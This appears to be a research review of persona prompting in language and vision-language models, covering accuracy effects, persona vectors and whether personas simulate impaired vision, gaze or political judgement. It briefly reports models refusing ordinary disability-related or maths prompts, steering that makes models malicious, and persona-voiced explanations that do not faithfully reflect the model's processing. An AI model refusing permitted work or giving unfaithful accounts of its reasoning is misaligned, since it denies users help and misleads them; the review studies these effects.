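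If a model chooses A with probability 0.8 when playing someone who likes risk and 0.5 when playing someone who avoids it, the difference in log odds is d = log 4 − log 1 = 1.39.

Zhou and colleagues measured 57 attributes in seven open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant. They predicted each effect after training by multiplying its size before training by a number called the gain. A single gain for all attributes would mean that training strengthens or weakens personas uniformly.

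In the model OLMo-3, separate gains for different attributes and tasks predicted answers to new questions better than a single gain did, by 3.1 points on a scale where 100 is perfect. Using gains from the other six models, adjusted only for overall strength, made the predictions 1.8 points worse on average. Persona effects therefore followed a pattern within one model, but that pattern was not much use for another. When the prompt was reworded, gains learned with the new wording predicted the effects better than the old gains did in all six models tested.

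Zhou and colleagues also compared the models' answers with surveys of real people. Versions that responded more strongly to personas were sometimes further from the human answers, so a large change between two personas does not show that a model impersonates them well.

### Knowledge, suppression or stereotype

When a model gives different results under two personas, it may be using knowledge it doesn't otherwise use, performing below its ability because the role seems to require it, or reproducing a stereotype. Comparing results with and without a persona can partly distinguish these explanations.

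If an expert persona brings out knowledge that a model otherwise leaves unused, the model should answer better with the persona than without one. Luz de Araujo and colleagues found some such gains, especially when the expert was chosen to fit the question, while Zheng and colleagues found none. Even when a persona helps, the cause is uncertain, because the persona also adds words related to the subject and lengthens the prompt.

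Suppression best explains the age results. ChatGPT's weights were the same when it wrote about a car going "vroom vroom" and when it wrote about a military-style SUV. As a 2-year-old, it left out details that it could supply in another role. The 4% accuracy measures how closely ChatGPT followed the request and is little evidence of what it knew. A user who asks for a 2-year-old presumably wants such omissions, so Luz de Araujo and colleagues count it as a success when less educated personas score lower. In the largest Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, accuracy followed the persona's level of education in 51% to 88% of tasks.

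Stereotypes are hard to separate from suppression, because what a model holds back depends on what it assumes about the role. Assuming limited ability is reasonable for a 2-year-old but prejudiced for a physically disabled person answering a mathematics question. The results of Cao and colleagues suggest that a model's performance can change even when the prompt doesn't explicitly ask it to imitate the persona's abilities.

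None of the three accounts explains why a persona's favourite colour should lower accuracy in mathematics. The prompt does not ask for lower ability, and people who like green are not stereotyped as bad at mathematics. Some of the difference between any two personas may therefore come from a general sensitivity to irrelevant text. An experiment on race or gender needs irrelevant personas as well as a neutral one to measure this sensitivity.

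### Role-play as a description of the model

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) offers a way to describe these results without attributing beliefs or intentions to the model. A language model continues a text in a way that fits its training data. If the text introduces a character, a likely continuation is something that such a character would say, so the paper describes the model as a simulator of characters.

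They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person asks a chatbot to think of an object and then guesses what it is from yes-or-no answers. A human player would choose an object at the start, but the chatbot only produces answers consistent with the earlier ones. If the person gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all the answers. Similarly, a persona prompt narrows the range of possible characters rather than selecting one, and the conversation narrows it further.

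On this account, the simulator's capacity is at least the sum of the capacities of all its characters, so a weak character does not imply a weak model. Likewise, a model playing a bird expert might write "I recognise it by its bill" because a bird expert would plausibly write that, whether or not the bill influenced the output. Shanahan and colleagues add that the model has no true voice behind the roles, so asking it to stop playing a role would only produce another one.

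Shanahan and colleagues' account does not predict when an expert persona will help. It fits equally well with higher accuracy, because experts tend to be right, and with lower accuracy, because the model may imitate an expert's manner without an expert's knowledge. They intended it as a high-level description and take no position on whether the model represents its characters internally.

### Persona vectors

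A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes how to use these vectors to monitor and control such traits. The main traits it covers are evil, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and a tendency to hallucinate.

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), researchers find a vector by contrasting the model's activations when a prompt tells it to show the trait with those when a prompt tells it to suppress the trait. In its simplest form,

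v = average activation with the trait − average activation without it.

Researchers can then steer the model with this vector. Adding the evil vector made models produce malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed them. Researchers could also use the vectors to predict how a model's character would shift after further training on narrow tasks. For example, training a model to write insecure code moved its activity toward the evil vector.

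Persona vectors with the same label, such as "evil", can produce noticeably different characters. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examined these vectors at successive stages of a model's pretraining. They changed most at the beginning but continued to develop throughout. Sadism became more common in the evil persona's text early on, while harm in the name of an ideal remained rare.

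Work on persona vectors also suggests that a prompt without a persona may not be a neutral control. Anthropic mapped how several open models represent personas and found a direction, the "Assistant Axis", linked to their default behaviour as a helpful assistant. This direction lies close to those of helpful, professional human characters. A chat model given no persona may therefore already be playing a role similar to an expert, in which case an expert persona would add little. That could help explain why expert personas so often fail to outperform the no-persona control, though the accuracy studies did not measure this direction.

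Evil and sycophancy are traits, whereas the personas in the 2023 experiments were ages, professions and social groups. To study one of those personas in the same way, researchers could extract a vector for "ornithologist" and add it while the model describes birds with no persona in the prompt. If CLIP then identified more birds from the descriptions, and random vectors of the same strength didn't have this effect, the vector would account for at least part of the expert persona's advantage. Reading the descriptions could show whether the vector added facts about birds or only field-guide vocabulary.

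## Whether a persona changes what a vision-language model sees

More recent studies give the persona and the image to the same VLM, unlike the 2023 experiment on birds and cars. This approach could be useful to designers, who have to check, for example, that signs are legible to people with poor eyesight and that subtitles stay on screen long enough for deaf viewers. Studies with real users are slow and expensive. A VLM prompted with "You have low vision" would be a cheap replacement if it answered as a person with low vision does.

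A persona could in principle affect the model's visual information. In a model like LLaVA, the image encoder runs without the text, so the persona cannot change the features it produces. But if the persona comes before the image in the prompt, the image tokens can attend to it inside the language model. A persona could also change only the answer or its wording, without affecting the visual information.

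### Knowing about an impairment

In *Not There Yet*, Natalie, Xu and colleagues (2025) asked 40 people with low vision about up to 25 images each. Participants described each image in their own words and answered six multiple-choice questions about objects, colours and numbers. GPT-4o then answered the same questions in the role of each participant. Agreement is the share of questions on which the model and the participant chose the same answer.

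| What the prompt contained | Agreement |
|---|---|
| A role with full vision | 0.59 |
| A role with an unspecified visual impairment | 0.59 |
| A role with no vision, and no image | 0.35 |
| The participant's diagnosis or account of their vision | 0.59 |
| The participant's answers about other images | 0.59 |
| Both kinds of information, best versions | 0.70 |

The participants answered 60.4% of the questions correctly on average, so a model that answers nearly every question correctly regardless of persona will agree with them about 60% of the time. GPT-4o came close to doing this, with an accuracy of 94% in the sighted role and 92% in the role with an unspecified impairment. A detailed account of the participant's vision did not raise agreement above about 60%.

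GPT-4o's descriptions changed more than its choices. In one description, it wrote that it could not identify specific details, but then mentioned plates, utensils and a background that might be tiles. When the prompt also included the participant's own answers about another image, GPT-4o wrote more cautiously and more often answered "I can't tell". One such example worked about as well as nine.

*Diagnosing Vision Language Models' Perception by Leveraging Human Methods* (Hayashi, Ozaki and colleagues, 2025) tests six models with Ishihara plates, the colour-blindness test that uses patterns of coloured dots containing a number. On one plate, people with normal colour vision read 8, but people with red-green colour blindness often read 3. All six models could explain the test and define the types of colour blindness. But when the prompt said "You are Protanopic" (red-blind) or named the green-blind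 type, no model gave the right number for that type on more than 24% of the plates.

Several of the models could hardly read the plates in any role, so their failures are weak evidence about personas. GPT-4o's results are more informative, because it read 90.5% of the plates correctly as a viewer with normal vision. It scored 23.6% as a red-blind viewer and 5.9% as a green-blind one. A score of 5.9% is one plate in 17, which a model could get by always answering like a normal viewer, since one plate shows 12 to everyone. The persona did have some effect, because GPT-4o's score fell to 71.4% when it answered as a blue-blind viewer, for whom the correct numbers are the same as for a normal viewer. Qwen2.5-VL often refused to answer prompts that used disability-related terms, much as ChatGPT-3.5 had refused mathematics questions in the study by Gupta and colleagues.

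### Telling and showing

Both studies mostly used models from 2024. Chen (2026), in *Telling Is Not Seeing*, tested three current commercial models, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, along with open ones. Chen separates three kinds of answer:

- For a persona answer, the model receives the original image and a persona, and answers as that person.
- For a changed-image answer, the model has no persona, but the researcher alters the image, for example by blurring it.
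- For an estimate, the model receives the original image and predicts how a group of people answered.

Chen compares these with data from real people. Where there is a normal condition and an impaired one, the comparison is

relative effect = change in the model's score / change in people's score.

If blur lowers people's accuracy by 40 points and the model's by 10, the relative effect is 0.25. A value of 1 means the model changes as much as people do.

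Chen also compares each persona with the simplest prediction from the facts it states. A persona that gives someone's eyesight as a number may help only because the number is useful, and a one-line rule could use it equally well. If the model with the persona predicts no better than that rule, there is no reason to think the model simulates the person.

#### Reading with low vision

The reading test uses published data on 56 people with low vision. The data include each person's letter-chart acuity, which is the smallest single letter they can identify, and their reading limit, which is the smallest print in which they can read sentences. Both are in logMAR, a scale on which larger values mean larger print and 0.1 is one line on an eye chart. The two measurements often differ. Macular disease, which damages the centre of the retina, can leave someone able to identify letters of a certain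 size but unable to read sentences printed at that size.

Each persona stated a reader's acuity, contrast sensitivity and diagnosis. The model then had to copy 24 sentences, all large enough for it to read, and the prompt gave the print size as a number. The three commercial models copied every sentence when they had no persona, but with one they stopped copying at or near the stated acuity. Gemini stopped within one chart line of it for 50 of the 56 readers.

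Simply predicting that the reading limit equals the acuity is wrong by an average of 0.15 logMAR, and no persona did better. Chen then checked whether the models departed from this rule when the readers did. For example, a reader with an acuity of 0.8 and a reading limit of 1.1 departs from it by +0.3, so a model simulating this reader should also stop well above 0.8. Across the 56 readers, the correlations between the models' departures and the readers' were at most 0.20, and none was clearly different from zero. A regression using the same three facts reached 0.38, so the persona contained relevant information that the models did not use.

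The regression had an advantage over the models because Chen fitted it to the reading limits of the other 55 people, which the models never received. The confidence interval for 0.38 (0.19 to 0.57) also overlaps with the best model's. The models' failure to beat the acuity rule is therefore the firmer result. When impersonating readers with macular disease, all three models also read smaller print than those readers can, an error that general medical knowledge should have prevented.

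Changing the image reproduced the average reader's limit but not the limits of individual readers. Chen used a filter to remove the detail that each reader's acuity and contrast sensitivity would hide. In five of seven models, the average reading limit came within about 0.1 logMAR of the readers' own average. For individual readers, the error was still one to two chart lines larger than the acuity rule's. The filter does not account for damage to the centre of the retina, which acuity and contrast sensitivity do not capture.

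#### Sorting colours

In the D-15 colour test, a person arranges 15 coloured caps in order of hue. A colour-blind person's mistakes show whether they are red-blind, green-blind or blue-blind. Chen gave the models 20 random layouts for each type and counted how often their mistakes matched the type in the persona.

| | Matches out of 60 |
|---|---|
| No persona | 0 |
| Persona, GPT-6 Sol | 13 |
| The green-blind order for every type | 20 |
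| Persona, Gemini | 37 |
| Persona, Opus | 44 |
| No persona, colours changed | 54 to 59 |
| The textbook order for the stated type | 60 |

Gemini and Opus matched all 20 layouts for green-blind viewers but only 2 and 7 for red-blind viewers, because they usually gave the green-blind order instead. They seem to have applied one memorised textbook pattern too widely. When Chen recoloured the caps to show what each type of viewer sees, the same models made nearly all the expected mistakes without a persona. So they can give a red-blind viewer's answers, but naming the condition is not enough to make them do so.

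This comparison uses group averages from 39 colour-blind people, only four of them blue-blind. It cannot show whether a model resembles any individual viewer.

#### Watching subtitles

The subtitle tests involve hearing and language as well as sight. In one task, viewers chose the better of two line breaks for 30 subtitled frames. Chen made a persona for each viewer from their language, age, gender, hearing and level of English. The persona changed each commercial model's agreement with that viewer by at most 0.002.

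People also varied far more than their personas. Some viewers chose the line break that kept a phrase together in 23% of frames, and others chose it in every frame. The spread across personas was 8 to 20 times smaller for two of the models and zero for Opus. But the stated facts did not predict which viewers preferred which breaks, so no model could have matched individuals from those facts alone. The test shows that a set of personas can understate how much people differ, even when each persona answers sensibly.

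The models also failed to reproduce a difference between groups. All 19 deaf and hard-of-hearing viewers preferred two-line subtitles to three-line ones, compared with 14 of 27 hearing English viewers. The models preferred two lines with every persona and without one. Testing only the deaf personas would therefore have shown perfect agreement, even though the persona didn't change the models' preference.

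### Describing blur

The clearest comparison between telling a model about poor eyesight and showing it a blurred image uses photos of everyday objects. In an existing experiment, four people with normal vision named the objects at eight levels of blur. Chen gave a model either the blurred photo or the sharp photo with a persona whose eyesight matched the blur.

Giving the models a persona with poor eyesight had no effect on accuracy in any of the 14 tested. The most severe persona had an acuity of 20/940, so the person must be 20 feet away to make out what others can at 940. People shown photos with the matching blur did no better than chance, while the models with this persona still named 84% to 98% of the photos correctly. Blurring the photo lowered accuracy in all 14 models, and in seven of them, including the three commercial ones, it did so by about as much as in people.

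The models did have information about the effect of blur. When Chen asked the commercial models to estimate how well people with each acuity would do, they predicted 80% to 98% of the real loss in performance. Step-by-step reasoning and example answers from people did not make Gemini use this information when it answered as a persona.

A persona changed the reading answers but not the object names, perhaps because only the reading test offered a shortcut. Its prompt contained both the print size and the acuity, so the model could compare two numbers. A photo of a dog has no such number, so to answer like someone with blurred vision, the model would have to work out which details that person would miss and what they would mistake the dog for.

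Chen also looked inside open models, placing the persona before the image so that it could influence the image tokens. In four models, the probability of the correct object was 0.94 to 0.95 both with and without the blur persona. Strongly blurring the photo reduced it to between 0.05 and 0.10. In three models, Chen trained probes, which are simple classifiers that read information from a model's internal activity. The probes identified the object equally well with and without the persona, whereas real blur removed most of that information. A second probe measured how blurred the photo was. The blur described in the persona changed this measurement by at most 17% of the change produced by the same amount of real blur.

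To check that the probes could detect an effect of text, Chen added a control instruction to name a different object. This instruction changed 82% to 99% of the answers, and the probes detected it. The blur persona also changed the models' internal activity, but in a direction almost unrelated to the change that blurring the image makes. Together with the unchanged probabilities, this is good evidence that the description did not reduce the visual information in these models. The commercial models' answers showed the same pattern, but it is unknown whether their visual information was also unaffected.

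### Illusions and estimates

A persona can lead a model to make a typical human mistake if the model already encodes which mistake to make. Chen tested this with ten types of visual illusion, such as two lines of similar length with arrow-like fins that make one look longer. The illusion effect is how much more often someone errs when the surroundings mislead than when they help.

| | Opus | GPT-6 Sol | Gemini |
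|---|---|---|---|
| Own answers, share of the human effect | 1% | 8% | 20% |
| Estimates of people's answers, share of the human effect | 76% | 65% | 85% |

Giving Gemini the persona of a young adult raised the illusion's effect on its own answers from 20% to 84% of the human value, and its errors tended to fall on the images that mislead people. The same persona barely changed the other two models' answers. Gemini could already estimate how people respond, so it probably used that knowledge to play the role. A user who saw only the answers might conclude that the model had experienced the illusion.

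Estimates can contain errors that nobody could identify without human data. Gemini and Sol predicted almost no effect for the Poggendorff illusion, in which a diagonal line passing behind a bar looks misaligned, although the illusion strongly misleads people. Opus and Gemini overestimated the effect of another illusion by a factor of four to five. An estimate for "adults" is also a single number, so it does not show how individuals differ.

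A model can show an illusion about as strongly as people do, but for a different reason. The open model Qwen2.5-VL-72B showed 99% of the human effect on the illusion with the fins. Both outward and inward fins distort the apparent length for people, but only outward fins did so for the model, and moving them 24 pixels away from the line removed 82% of the effect. The model was apparently counting part of the fins as part of the line.

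### Where a persona says it would look

A persona may have more influence on which parts of an image a model selects. *Persona Lenses* (Shin, 2026) gave VLMs screenshots of web pages with numbered markers on the headlines, pictures and links. The model played a person with a long list of characteristics and wrote a simulated scanpath, listing which markers that person would look at, in what order and for how long. This "gaze" is part of the model's text output, so it is separate from attention inside the network.

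Each persona came in two versions that differed in one interest, such as "Passionate about Sports" and "Averse about Sports". Dwell share is the fraction of total viewing time spent on the matching section of the page, and

persona effect = dwell share of the passionate version − dwell share of the averse version.

If the passionate version spends 9 of 30 seconds on sports and the averse version 3, the effect is 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2.

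Shin compared three ways of strengthening this effect, which the paper calls lenses:

- The text lens adds a step. The model first writes a note about what this person would look at on the page, and the note then becomes part of the prompt for the scanpath.
- The pixel lens changes the screenshot. A separate image-text encoder finds the regions that match the persona's interests, and a program turns their markers red for liked topics and grey for disliked ones.
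- The weight lens trains the model itself through reinforcement learning. If D is the dwell share on the relevant section, the reward is D for the passionate version and 1 − D for the averse one. A scanpath earns nothing if it fails a test of naturalness, for example by containing too few stops.

The table shows results for sports on artificially generated pages. The second column of figures comes from copies of these pages that keep the headlines and photos but leave out the words that name each topic. For example, a "Sports" heading became "Latest".

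| | Persona effect | Without topic names | Added by text lens | Added by pixel lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 0.076 | −0.001 | 0.288 | 0.013 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.191 | 0.092 | 0.128 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.296 | 0.073 | 0.146 | 0.010 |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 0.461 | 0.370 | 0.044 | 0.015 |

The effect was larger in the larger Qwen models, but much of it depended on the headings. Without the headings, the 32B model's effect on sports fell by about three quarters, so the model may mostly have matched the word "Sports" in the persona with the same word on the page. GPT-6.1 Terra's effect fell by only a fifth, so it must have used other content, such as the headlines or photos.

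The weight lens worked on interests that Shin had left out of training. Training raised the 4B model's persona effect on fashion from 0.066 to 0.369, about the same level as in the untrained 32B model. With a weaker naturalness test, training produced caricatures, in which the number of stops fell from a median of 27 to between 7 and 13 and more than half of the averse scanpaths never touched the disliked section.

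#### Knitting and sleep schedules

A good method should also leave the gaze unchanged when a change of persona is irrelevant to the page. Shin switched five attributes, including sleep schedule, a liking for rock music and an interest in knitting, in each of the three Qwen models. The text lens responded differently from the ordinary prompt in 12 of the 15 tests, and the pixel lens in only one. One attribute, a liking for Korean food, was partly relevant because some pages had a food section. Without it, the text lens responded differently in 10 of 12 tests.

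The responses were only 5% to 12% as large as the text lens's response to sports, and they may not reflect anything specific to people who knit. Swapping the order of two phrases in the persona moved the text-lens gaze about as much, and a further test did not show that the response to irrelevant attributes was larger than this. More likely, the model writes a slightly different note whenever the persona changes at all, and the scanpath changes with the note. The fault was more serious in the trained 9B model, which responded to knitting and rock music in every training run, at 41% to 75% of its response to sports.

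#### Reported gaze and internal attention

Shin tested whether the model also attended more to the preferred section by measuring attention from the generated scanpath to the image in the last quarter of the layers. In the 4B model, the text lens raised the persona effect by 0.184 for fashion and 0.192 for travel, but it raised the matching difference in attention by only 0.001 and 0.010. A sentence listing the markers a person would like or avoid moved the scanpath more, again with little change in attention. The model can follow text about where someone would look without attending to that part of the page differently.

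Shin then blocked attention from the scanpath to the preferred section. Blocking it in the last quarter of the layers left 86% of the text lens's effect on fashion and 46% on travel. Blocking it in every layer left 56% and 35%. Some of the effect therefore depended on access to the section, though blocking does not remove information from the section that other tokens already carry. Training can also change attention. In the 9B model, the weight lens raised attention to the preferred section for both interests that Shin had left out of training.

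No public gaze data exists from people who match these personas, so Shin could measure how far apart two personas were but not whether either was accurate. A stronger lens could therefore make the simulation worse. For example, if real sports fans and people who dislike sports differed by 0.10, the 4B model's effect of 0.076 would be closer than the 32B model's 0.296. Shin did compare the scanpaths with those of ordinary viewers in an eye-tracking dataset, and the text lens tended to make them less similar.

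### Descriptions, reasons and judgements

Personas also change how VLMs explain and judge what is in a picture. da Silva, Ratto and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Prompting in Multimodal Urban Perception*, gave photos of 50 urban scenes to Qwen3-VL and Gemma 4. The personas combined gender, economic status, political orientation and personality. For each photo, each model wrote a caption, rated the scene from negative to positive and justified the rating.

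da Silva and colleagues turned the texts into embeddings and measured their cosine similarity. For each attribute, they calculated

difference = average similarity within a group − average similarity between groups.

Economic status had the largest effect, and it changed justifications more than captions. Captions were more similar when two personas shared an economic status than when they didn't, but by at most 0.021. A difference of 0.02 would mean, for example, a similarity of 0.90 between two low-income personas and 0.88 between a low-income and a high-income persona. For justifications, the difference was 0.062 in Qwen3-VL and 0.101 in Gemma 4. Gender made little difference to either captions or justifications.

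The model seems to describe the same scene but give different reasons. This is partly because the prompt told it to write the caption independently of the persona and the justification in the persona's voice. Some justifications may also have been alike because they repeated words from the persona. The experiment shows that a VLM can keep its description stable while changing its reasons, but not that it would do so without the instruction. Da Silva and colleagues had no ratings from people with the personas' characteristics, and they warn against treating the personas as simulations of social groups.

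Political personas can have little effect on how a vision-language model classifies images. In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) asked IDEFICS-3 to decide whether memes were harmful, using 60 personas from four political quadrants. Agreement between personas (kappa) was 0.863 within a quadrant and 0.851 between quadrants. When they explicitly labelled personas as left-wing or right-wing, a gap appeared on a harder set of tweets with images. Agreement was 0.849 and 0.859 within the two sides, and 0.807 between them.

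*Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), a later study that tested six models on text and memes, qualifies this result. Personas again hardly changed overall accuracy, but models labelled content harmful more or less readily depending on the persona's ideology. Labels agreed more between personas of the same ideology, particularly in larger models. On a task about political targets, models tended to defend their persona's side and play down harmful content aimed at the other.

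Accuracy can hide such a bias. Suppose 50 of 100 memes are harmful. One persona flags 45 harmful memes and 15 harmless ones, and another flags 35 harmful memes and 5 harmless ones. Both classify 80 memes correctly, but the first flags 60 and the second only 40. This difference in judgement can arise even if the model recognises the same things in the pictures under both personas.

### Explanations and stand-ins

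Chen's and Shin's results are compatible because the personas they tested place different demands on the model. A model given an interest can select matching words or pictures on the page, but a model given an impairment has to do without information it already has. Shin's additional tests support this, since six perceptual traits had no detectable effect on the 9B model's scanpaths, although the model mostly reported those traits correctly when asked. A prompt can therefore redirect the gaze a model reports without changing its perception.

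This matters when a persona's answer includes a reason. Suppose a VLM in a low-vision role is shown a sharp photo and writes, "I can't make out the face because it looks blurred." The reason is plausible, but it came from the persona and is not a faithful account of a visual difficulty. In Chen's experiments, a description of blur did not remove the information needed to recognise an object. In the reading test, "the print is smaller than I can read" would be closer to faithful, because the stated acuity determined where the model stopped. It would still describe a comparison of two numbers in the prompt, not an experience of trying to read.

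A simulated scanpath needs the same caution. A scanpath in which a sports fan looks at the football results first is the model's prediction about a reader. Its list of markers does not show which parts of the page the model itself used. Finding that out would require an attribution map or an intervention.

Personas fail most clearly as stand-ins for people whose difficulties differ from the textbook case, which is where designers would need them most. Changing the image is a better option when a condition's effect on it is known, as with colour blindness or simple blur. But a filter can be correct on average and still wrong for individual readers, as the low-vision filter shows. Chen tested only short personas built from templates, and richer ones might do better. Chen recommends comparing any simulated viewer with people who have the condition and with a rule based on the stated facts, and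 checking results for individual people and items as well as averages.

The most useful addition to a persona so far has been the person's own answers, though a designer has to collect these from the person the model was supposed to replace. Natalie and colleagues raised agreement from 0.59 to 0.70 by combining a person's answers with information about their vision. In Chen's line-break task, ten of a viewer's own choices let the models predict the other 20 about as well as a simple statistical predictor, and adding the persona to those choices did not improve the predictions.
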